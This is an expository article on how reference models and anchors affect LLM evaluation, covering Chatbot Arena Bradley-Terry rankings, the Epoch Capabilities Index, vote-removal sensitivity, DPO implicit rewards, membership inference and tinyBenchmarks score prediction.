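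Smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model remained even with balanced order. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus on 68% of instructions, so the model predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus on 68%, but it won on 72%. The difference is about one and a half standard errors if the three win rates are independent, so it could be chance.

The researchers also ranked the models against each of the 20 references in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. The rankings may still be similar, because eight models out of place could mean four swaps between neighbours, which would leave Kendall's tau at 0.96.

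These results suggest that circles like the one in the example are rare between whole models, at least for the judges and models of 2023 and 2024. The order of models with similar ratings still depends on the reference.

### What a round robin gains

Xu, Ruis and colleagues ran a full round robin with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, fitted a Bradley-Terry model and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's. With AlpacaEval's correction for length, switching from a single reference to the round robin raised Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863 and Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in the two rankings, from 0.950 to 0.964.

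Twenty models make 190 pairs, so those values of tau mean that the round robin reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13, or from 35 to 30 without the length correction. The length correction alone reduced the single-reference ranking's wrong pairs from 35 to 17, so correcting one known bias of the judge helped over three times as much as replacing the reference. A round robin can't correct such a bias, because the bias affects every match.

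The round robin also used far more data, with 190 pairings instead of 19, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues judged each pair of answers four times. Some of the improvement may come from this extra judging. When Xu, Gaur and colleagues mixed references without increasing the number of judgments, they found no gain over a typical single reference. In the 22-reference experiment, several single references agreed with human voters better than the all-pairs ranking did.

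The Bradley-Terry formula can't produce an improvement without matches between test models. Suppose test model i has played only the reference R and has won wᵢ of nᵢ matches. The fit chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely, and model i's results depend only on uᵢ − u_R. The best choice makes the predicted win rate equal to the observed one:

σ(uᵢ − u_R) = wᵢ / nᵢ, so uᵢ = u_R + log(wᵢ / (nᵢ − wᵢ)).

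With the reference's strength u_R set to zero, each model's strength is the log-odds of its win rate against the reference, so the models stay in the same order. The fit can't reveal circular preferences, because it has one free strength for each win rate and therefore always matches the win rates exactly. A leaderboard that converts win rates against one opponent into Elo-style ratings only puts the same information on a different scale.

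A full round robin needs many more pairings as the pool grows, so Xu, Ruis and colleagues also tested Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, which needs fewer. A new model first plays a random opponent on all the instructions. After each pairing, the scheme refits the ratings and matches the new model with the closest-rated opponent it hasn't yet met. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the pool's size, so a model joining 19 others needs five opponents rather than 19. Building the whole 20-model ranking takes 65 pairings instead of 190. The resulting ranking's agreement with Chatbot Arena was nearly identical to the full round robin's.

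### Who sets the zero

Rating all the models together still leaves the zero point of the scale to be set by convention. Fang and colleagues list two common ways to set it, which are to make all the strengths sum to zero or to set one chosen competitor's strength to zero. With the first, adding a strong model lowers every other model's rating. If ten models average zero and an eleventh joins 2 units above that average, each of the ten drops by 0.18.

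Chatbot Arena has used the second method, fixing the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, at 1,114 points (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). If new votes lower Mixtral's estimated strength by 10 points relative to the other models, their published ratings all rise by 10 while Mixtral's stays at 1,114. The other models' order and the gaps between them don't change, but whether one of them passes 1,400 could depend partly on Mixtral's results.

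The Epoch Capabilities Index needs two fixed models because both its zero and its unit are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks by using models with scores on several of them. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, as in item response theory. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

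Epoch first fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes together on a raw scale where the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes multiply to one. The fit is Bayesian and produces thousands of plausible sets of values. Epoch then shifts and stretches each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. If x is a model's raw capability, s is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and g is GPT-5's, the published value is

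130 + 20 × (x − s) / (g − s).

Since every set of values puts the two anchor models at exactly 130 and 150, neither has any uncertainty. A table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at 150.00 with no interval and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93 with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. GPT-5's uncertainty has moved into the intervals of the other models, which describe their positions relative to the anchors, so the missing interval doesn't mean that its capability is better known. Two of those other models can have overlapping intervals even when the fit clearly separates them, because part of the uncertainty is common to both.

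Errors in the anchors matter more for models far from them. Suppose a model has an index of 170, which puts it twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If new results raise GPT-5's raw capability enough to widen the gap between the anchors by 5%, the other model's index falls to 130 + 40 / 1.05, or 168.1, even though its own raw capability hasn't changed.

The anchor can also change. In a reply under the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the upper anchor is GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but the later table gives 150.00 to the high setting. Epoch AI notes that it may revisit the calibration points as it adds models and benchmarks. Old and new index values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same fit.

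Ho and colleagues' original method pulled capabilities slightly towards zero. The current index uses wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, so it has little of this pull. But it assumes that the benchmarks have similar slopes, and it estimates from the data how much the slopes vary. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

The index still depends on which models are in the pool, because their scores affect the estimated difficulty of each benchmark. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability of about 150 when the benchmark's difficulty is 145.4. If other developers trained their models specifically for ARC-AGI and the estimated difficulty fell by 2 points, the same 72% would correspond to about 148. A model's rating also depends on its other results, so it would fall by less than 2 points. But a developer that hadn't trained for the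 benchmark could still get a lower rating because others had.

### Who meets whom

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, an uneven match schedule makes some ratings less precise but doesn't bias them. If the model is wrong, the schedule can change the ranking. In the circular example, suppose A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, with the same 60% win rates. The three-way tie becomes the ranking A, C, B, with strengths of 0.17, 0 and −0.17, because the fit gives most weight to the matches between A and B.

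Evaluators can correct for this by giving less weight to votes on common pairings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) do this when analyzing Arena votes in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, following a method from Chatbot Arena's paper. The correction restores the tie in the example, but it doesn't help with duplicate models or with pairs that have never been compared.

Chatbot Arena has shown some models far more often than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million matches between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has submitted models to the leaderboard. In a sample from early 2025, the most-shown OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Arena's organisers say in *Our Response* that they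 show the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can bias the ratings because users' prompts change over time, and a retired model's rating comes from matches on an earlier mixture of prompts. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

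To show how this could distort a ranking, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 matches came mostly from the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. Retiring one model halfway through produced a completely different ranking from keeping it. The researchers invented these win rates, and large reversals between tasks make the effect easy to produce, so the simulation doesn't measure how much retirement has changed the real leaderboard. Arena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

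Retiring models can also break the links between old and new ones. A Bradley-Terry fit is finite and unique only if, however the pool is split in two, each group has at least one win against the other. Even when this holds, having few matches between old and new models can make their comparison unreliable. Suppose ten old models and ten new ones have each played thousands of matches within their own group, but only 100 matches connect the groups, all between one old model and one new one. If that pair is about even, the estimated difference in their strength has a standard error of 0.2 in log-odds, or about 35 points on Arena's scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. This error shifts every new model relative to every old one, and more votes within either group wouldn't reduce it.

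### Who is in the pool

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) removed whole models from existing datasets and refitted the ratings. For each dataset, they chose the model whose removal they expected to change the ranking most. Removing the chosen model from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models took away 6.2% of the votes. Twenty-eight other models changed position, one by ten places, and the top ten had five changes of membership.

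Kendall's tau fell by only 0.03, meaning roughly 30 of the 1,953 remaining pairs changed order. Many models have nearly equal ratings, so a small shift can move a model several places. Removing any 6.2% of the votes would cause some of this movement. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 expert-written questions with only six models, the same test removed 30% of the votes and changed no positions.

Companies can also influence which of their models enter the public ranking. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that publishes only its best-scoring variant benefits from luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and reported about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption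 about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

Arena's objection seems right to me about luck. If voters really do like some variants more than others, and the company picks the one they like best, that variant's higher rating is accurate. The published rating would still be a poor guide to the company's typical model.

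Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is correct, since each extends about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is slightly more than one standard error of the difference. The test therefore found no bias in the ratings, but it showed that noise can put four models between two identical ones.

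### Who votes

A single rating for each model also averages over the preferences of everyone who votes. Moondra and colleagues used about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages to fit a separate ranking for each language family, then compared these with the overall ranking. In the language-family rankings, the overall top five were an average of 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. Grok 4, one of those five, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

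Some of this must be noise, because the researchers fitted rankings to groups of as few as 50 votes, too few to order 52 models reliably. But grouping votes by language separated the models much more sharply than grouping them at random, which suggests that language has a real effect.

Another of their findings is weaker evidence of disagreement between groups. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each is offset by someone else's opposite vote on the same two models. The same percentage would cancel out if voters all had the same tastes and preferred the better model 64% of the time, because 36 of every 100 votes would go the other way and cancel 36 of the majority's votes.

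An evaluator can give each language a fixed weight so that changes in the site's audience don't move the ratings, but someone still has to choose the weights. A company that serves only Arabic speakers would do better to use a ranking from Arabic votes, if there are enough of them.

### How much a few votes can change

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top model. Trying every set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that supported the leader most, refitted the ratings and checked whether the order had changed.

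In the Chatbot Arena data, removing two of the 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview, the model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its reference, past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In those votes, it had lost once to Vicuna 13B and once to StripedHyena Nous 7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets have a large effect because each result changes a rating in proportion to how much it differs from the prediction. A loss differs from the prediction by 0.5 in an even match and by 0.95 in a match the model had a 95% chance of winning.

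Even so, by my calculation, removing the two votes that GPT-4-1106-preview lost raised its rating by only about a quarter of an Arena point. The standard error of that rating is roughly four or five points, given the model's 7,387 matches in this dataset. The top two models were practically tied before the removal, so ranking first meant very little.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test and tried reversing votes. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the top-ranked model.

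| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
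| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

Both groups used approximate searches, so removing fewer votes than they found might also work. That explains how one search could find a set of 179 votes to remove on WebDev Arena when the other found a set of only 18. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because experts judged its carefully designed questions. It also has only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. The basketball result shows that professional competitions with clear rules can be just as sensitive when the best teams are close.

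Confidence intervals give some protection. In the Chatbot Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing two votes was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but it took 19 for the lower model to overtake the higher one with no overlap between their intervals. Across their datasets, requiring separate intervals meant that about 13 times as many changes were needed on average.

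The ranking as a whole is much harder to change than any one model's position. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 most influential Chatbot Arena votes they could find, and Kendall's tau fell to about 0.985, which means about 15 of 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Reversing 30 random votes had almost no effect.

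## What does a likelihood-ratio score take from its reference model?

The log-likelihood ratio, log p_T(text) − log p_R(text), subtracts the log-probability that the reference model R gives the text. If one reference gives the text a log-probability 3 higher than another does, switching to it lowers the score by exactly 3, whatever probability T assigns. A text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so an unusual probability from R for a single token can shift the score noticeably. Suppose a text contains a rare surname that most models would give a probability of 0.1, but R gives it 0.001. That token alone makes the score log(0.1 / 0.001), or 4.6, higher than it would be with a typical reference. In a win rate, by contrast, one unusual answer from the reference can change only one verdict out of several hundred.

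Researchers use likelihood-ratio scores to work out which answers a model has learned to favour, and to test whether a text was in a model's training data.

### The implicit reward

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the older method, they first train a separate reward model on these choices to give each answer a numerical reward. They then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high rewards. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy's starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. The policy's probabilities then imply a reward for every answer.

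Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this implicit reward in full. In outline, with x for the prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference:

1. Training tries to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.
2. The best possible policy is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1.
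3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β [log π(y₁|x) − log π(y₂|x)] − β [log π_ref(y₁|x) − log π_ref(y₂|x)].

The reference generally gives the two answers different probabilities, so it doesn't cancel. Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt, so the log-ratio can rank answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts.

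Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy assigns a log-probability of −40 to answer A and −42 to answer B. The table shows the implicit rewards, leaving out the Z(x) term, with two different references and with no reference.

| Reference | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −45 | −50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Second | −46 | −44 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
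| None | 0 | 0 | −4.0 | −4.2 | A |

The policy is about 7 times as likely to produce A as B. B still gets a higher implicit reward with the first reference, because that reference is about 148 times as likely to produce A as B. The policy has moved towards B compared with the first reference, and the implicit reward measures this movement, not which answer the policy is now more likely to give. Changing β would change the size of the reward gaps but not their direction.

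The two references aren't equally valid here. The derivation holds only for the reference used in training, so an evaluator who substitutes another model, q, gets

β log(π / q) = β log(π / π_ref) + β log(π_ref / q).

The last term reflects a difference between two reference models, not anyone's preferences. If the first reference in the table is the right one, switching to the second adds 0.1 to A's reward and subtracts 0.6 from B's, which reverses their order.

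Even the right reference doesn't guarantee a correct reward. Step 2 assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, and real networks can't. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference gives all three the same probability. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and it can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the training pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the first answer's probability. The second answer, which has the highest true reward, then ends up with the lowest implicit reward. The policy and the mix of training pairs cause this error, so changing the reference wouldn't reliably fix it.

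### Scoring without the reference

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* that some developers release a DPO model without saying which reference model they used. A common workaround is to set the reference's probability to 1 for every answer, as Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) do in *Reward Auditor* when a reference is unavailable. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the reward then depends only on the policy.

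This still amounts to choosing a reference, one that gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, and answers with rare words have lower probabilities than answers with common ones. A real reference has much the same tendencies as the policy, so subtracting its log-probability removes most of their effect. Without that subtraction, an answer of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 scores 150 points below an answer of 50 tokens with the same average, before multiplying by β.

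*RM-Bench* (2024) measured how much the reference model matters. In the benchmark, a reward model picks the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. The worse answer contains an error or has some other fault, such as refusing a harmless request. The researchers tested four DPO models with and without their reference model, tulu-2-13b. Each DPO model was trained on a different set of preferences, and the researchers also tested four ordinary reward models trained on the same sets.

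| Training preferences | DPO model with reference | DPO model without reference | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Removing the reference lowered scores by 6 to 14 points, although the trained models were the same. DPO models scored higher than ordinary reward models on all four sets with the reference, but lower on all four without it.

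Length may explain why the scores without a reference are so close to chance. *RM-Bench* includes a short, a long and a formatted version of each answer, and compares every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one. A score that simply favoured short answers would get about as many of these comparisons right as wrong.

Lambert and colleagues likewise report that ten DPO models lost accuracy when scored without their references. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, still subtracts the reference. It scores a DPO model by summing the differences in log-probability between the model and its reference over all tokens, and notes that this requires the matching reference.

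Some newer training methods, such as SimPO and ORPO, don't use a reference model, so it is correct to leave the reference out of the score for a model trained that way. SimPO also averages log-probabilities over the length of the answer, and a score for a SimPO model should do the same.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Auditors use it to check whether a model leaks private records. Evaluators similarly want to know whether their test questions were in the training data.

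Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts they were trained on, so the simplest test for training data is to look for texts with a high likelihood. But models also give high probabilities to easy texts, so an easy text that the model wasn't trained on can score better than a hard one from its training data (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025, *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*). Subtracting a reference model's log-probability corrects for this, provided that the same texts are easy for the reference model and it wasn't trained on the text in question.

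The table below gives invented numbers for a model T that a hospital has trained on its medical notes. The log-probabilities are averages per token.

| Text | In T's training data? | T | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard legal disclaimer | No | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Medical note | Yes | −2.8 | −3.4 | 0.6 |
| Same note, but the reference saw it too | Yes | −2.8 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
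| Another medical note | No | −2.9 | −3.6 | 0.7 |

Raw likelihood wrongly picks out the disclaimer as the training text. Subtracting the reference's log-likelihood correctly gives the medical note the higher score. In the third row, the reference was also trained on the note, so the subtraction removes the signal the auditor is looking for. In the last row, T was not trained on the note but has learned from other medical notes how such notes usually read. The reference has not learned this, so the unseen note gets the highest score of all.

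*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared raw likelihood with the plain log-ratio on nine combinations of model and dataset. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Raw likelihood averaged 0.65 and the log-ratio 0.78.

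The improvement is of limited use to an auditor who must avoid false accusations. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of unseen texts, on average raw likelihood caught 2.5% of the training texts and the log-ratio caught 5.1%.

### Thousands of references

A more thorough method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), trains many reference models. Some have the text in their training data and others don't. For each group, LiRA fits a bell curve to the models' losses on the text (a loss is a negative log-probability, so lower means more likely). It then compares how well the two curves explain the test model's loss:

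LiRA score = p_in(T's loss) / p_out(T's loss).

Suppose the models that trained on the text have losses around 2.8, the others have losses around 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If T's loss is 2.85, the ratio is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125), or 2.7, so this loss is 2.7 times as probable if T trained on the text as if it didn't. No single reference has a coefficient of −1. Each one only helps to estimate its group's loss distribution, and the quirks of individual models partly average out.

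Training many language models as references is expensive, and until recently researchers had tried it only with small ones. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each one on a random half of a pool of web texts, so about half the models were trained on any given text.

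Researchers tested how many references LiRA needs by attacking a 140-million-parameter model that had trained once on 7 million texts. Increasing the number of references from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, to 0.678. These figures imply an AUC of only about 0.56 with a single reference. Going from 128 to 256 added just 0.2%, and the AUC never reached 0.7.

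When there are only a few references, how the method uses them also matters. A rival method, RMIA, divides the test model's result on a text by the references' average, then checks whether this ratio is high compared with the ratios for other texts. With four references, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 compared with 0.658 for RMIA.

Adding more reference models had stopped helping, so the remaining errors probably come from the model under attack, which was trained on each text only once and retained little trace of most of them. In support of this, Hayes and colleagues found that when they trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

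### Swapping the reference

Ilić and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the reference model. They trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on news articles from the XSum dataset, then tried to tell 1,000 of its training texts from 1,000 unseen ones.

Their score is a variation on the log-ratio that uses only the tokens the trained model fails to predict, because the effect of training is clearest there. At each of these tokens, it subtracts the reference's log-probability from the trained model's. It then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. If training changed the log-probabilities of three such tokens by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

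| Reference | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL before the training on news | 0.895 |
| The same model, trained on text generated by the test model | 0.891 |
| The same model, trained on Wikipedia articles | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT2, a much smaller model | 0.789 |
| GPT-2-XL with random weights | 0.591 |
| The test model itself | 0.500 |

The last row is a check on the method, because subtracting a model from itself gives every text a score of zero. A network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so using it is close to using no reference. Results still differ widely among the other references. With DistilGPT2, the score put 21% of pairs (one training text and one unseen text) in the wrong order, twice as many as with the original GPT-2-XL. DistilGPT2 can process any text that GPT-2-XL can, but the two models differ in which texts they give low probability, and that difference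 directly affects the score.

The top two references are effectively tied, since each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.007. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset. It also doesn't show how much the same swaps would degrade the plain log-ratio, which has no obvious protection against them.

### Is a model's own earlier checkpoint the right reference?

Ilić and colleagues recommend using a saved copy of the model from just before the training in question as the reference, so that the difference in log-probability measures what that training changed. This seems sound if the evaluator wants to measure that change, because any other reference would mix in differences of size, design and earlier training. The case is even stronger for DPO, where the reference mathematically has to be the one used in training, which is usually the model's starting point.

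But what training changed and whether a text was in the training data are different questions. Ilić and colleagues' own model of the problem splits the change at each token into two parts:

change = memorisation + generalisation.

A model memorises a text by training on it, and generalises to it by training on other texts. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's log-likelihood leaves both effects in the score, which is why the unseen medical note in the invented example scored highest.

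In the XSum experiment, generalisation did little harm on average. The log-probability of the correct token rose by an average of 0.30 in training texts and 0.02 in unseen ones. These averages cover only tokens that the trained model still got wrong, so they leave out many of the tokens on which general learning helped most. The rise also varied widely between texts. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of unseen texts, the falsely flagged ones had an average rise of 0.41, more than the typical training text. These texts were short, at 94 tokens compared with 363 for all unseen texts, and the earlier checkpoint had done unusually badly on them.

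A reference trained on similar texts, but not on the one in question, would also remove the effect of generalisation from the score, as LiRA's second group of models does. An easier substitute is to train the earlier checkpoint on text generated by the test model, which should resemble that model's private training data. This didn't improve results in the swap test. SPV-MIA, an older method built on the same idea, beat the plain log-ratio in all six comparisons on Wikipedia and AG News texts but did worse in all three on XSum. Because SPV-MIA also compares texts with paraphrases, these results don't isolate the effect of the reference.

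The earlier checkpoint must also not have been trained on the text. Lu and colleagues state this assumption, which is reasonable for a hospital's private records. It is much riskier for a public benchmark, whose questions may have been in the web data the model was originally trained on. If they were, the log-ratio can show only whether later training raised their likelihood further.

For that original training, an earlier checkpoint doesn't work well as a reference. The model before training has random weights, and such a network was nearly useless as a reference in the swap test. A checkpoint from partway through is weaker and has already seen some of the data. Hayes and colleagues therefore had to train their references from scratch, which few evaluators could afford to do for a leading model.

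## What do earlier models contribute when a score is predicted from a few questions?

Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cite figures of over 4,000 GPU hours, or more than $10,000, for running one model through HELM, a large collection of tests. Benchmark prediction avoids most of that cost by asking the model only a few questions and inferring its results on the rest from a reference population of earlier models.

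A few questions can be enough to predict a score because models' answers are correlated. If nearly all the earlier models that solved question 12 also solved questions 40 and 97, a new model's answer to question 12 is evidence about the other two. But the correlations come from earlier models, and a new model may not share them.

### How tinyBenchmarks works

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Polo and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on all of them from its answers to 100.

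1. They collected public records of which questions each of 395 models had answered correctly. Three quarters of the models served as the reference population and the rest as test models.
2. They fitted an item response model to the reference population. It gives each model l several abilities θₗ and each question i a difficulty βᵢ and a set of slopes αᵢ, one for each ability. The chance of a correct answer is σ(αᵢ·θₗ − βᵢ).
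3. They sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar slopes and difficulties and picked the question nearest the centre of each. A question's weight is its cluster's share of the benchmark.
4. The test model, T, answers these 100 questions. The method finds the abilities that best fit its answers, keeping the slopes and difficulties fixed.
5. The item response model then gives T's chance of answering each of the other 13,900 questions correctly.

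With n questions answered out of N, the first estimate, called p-IRT, fills in the missing answers with these chances:

p-IRT = (n/N) × (T's average on the n questions) + (1 − n/N) × (average predicted chance on the others).

The item response model may be wrong, so the final estimate, gp-IRT, mixes p-IRT with the weighted average of T's own answers:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted average of T's answers) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT, where λ = b² / (σ²/n + b²).

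Here σ² is the variance of a model's results across questions, and b is the typical error of the item response predictions. T's own average gets more weight when there are more questions or when the predictions are less reliable. Polo and colleagues divide σ² by 4 for the chosen questions, because those questions should represent the benchmark better than a random sample.

Suppose σ² is 0.24, as it is for a model with 60% accuracy, and b is 2 percentage points. Then λ is 0.0004 / (0.0006 + 0.0004), or 0.4. If T's weighted average is 70% and p-IRT gives 66%, the final estimate is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 66, or 67.6%.

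The method's estimates differed from the true MMLU accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average, and by at most 4 points for 98 of 99 test models. For a model with 60% accuracy, averaging over 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 380 questions. By this rough measure, using the earlier models saved about 280 questions.

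The results were similar when the test models were the most recent quarter of the models, and only slightly worse for 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance. But a recent model isn't necessarily stronger than earlier ones, so neither test shows what happens when a model is much stronger than the reference models. Polo and colleagues warn that errors could be larger if capabilities rise quickly, or if a new model fails easy questions but solves hard ones. They recommend updating the chosen questions and the item response model with newer models' results.

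### How much of the estimate comes from the 100 answers?

In the p-IRT formula, T's own answers have a direct weight of 100/14,000, or 0.7%. They also affect the estimate indirectly, because they determine T's abilities, which affect every prediction.

Suppose the 100 questions all have difficulty 0, the other 13,900 all have difficulty 1, and every slope is 1. If T answers 73 of the 100 correctly, its best-fitting ability is 0.99 and its predicted accuracy on the rest is 49.9%. If it answers 74 correctly, its ability is 1.05 and the prediction is 51.1%. T's plain average rises by one point, and the estimate rises by slightly more.

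The earlier models still matter a great deal, because the difficulty of 1 comes from them. If the unseen questions have a difficulty of only 0.5 for T, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar ones, T would answer 62% of them correctly, 12 points more than predicted. An estimate can therefore respond fully to the test model's data and still depend heavily on the reference population. (Time-horizon estimates have a similar structure, but their difficulties come from how long people take to complete each task.)

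The mixing weight λ also comes from earlier models. Polo and colleagues estimate b by fitting the item response model to some of the reference population and measuring its errors on the rest. If b is 2 points for those models but the predictions for T are 10 points too low, λ stays at 0.4 and the final estimate is about 6 points too low. With the correct b of 10 points, λ would be 0.94 and the error would be less than 1 point.

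### When the new model is stronger

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with records of at least 84 models for each benchmark. Every method could use a test model's answers to only 50 questions. One set of tests used randomly chosen test models, which resembled the reference population. The other used the weakest half of the models as the reference population and the strongest 30% as test models.

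With similar models, a very simple method did better than most others. It picks 50 questions at random and uses the reference population to fit a regression that predicts a model's full score from its answers to those questions. Repeating this with 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the best set reduced the average error only from 2.9 points to 2.7. Choosing questions carefully, as tinyBenchmarks and several other methods do, therefore seems to matter much less than learning how the answers relate to the full score.

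The table gives average errors in percentage points and, for each error, the number of random questions a plain average would need to match it. The conversion uses the rule that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For the regression with similar models, the result is 50 × (4.8/2.9)², or about 140 questions.

| Method, with 50 answers from the test model | Error, similar models | Equivalent random questions | Error, stronger models | Equivalent random questions |
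|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 50 | 4.6 | 50 |
| Random questions plus regression | 2.9 | 140 | 13.6 | 6 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 95 | 5.1 | 40 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 105 | 4.7 | 50 |
| Corrected estimator (explained below) | 3.3 | 105 | 4.0 | 65 |

With stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average. An evaluator could have matched the regression's accuracy by asking six random questions and ignoring the earlier models. gp-IRT roughly tied with the plain average, perhaps because it gives some weight to T's raw answers.

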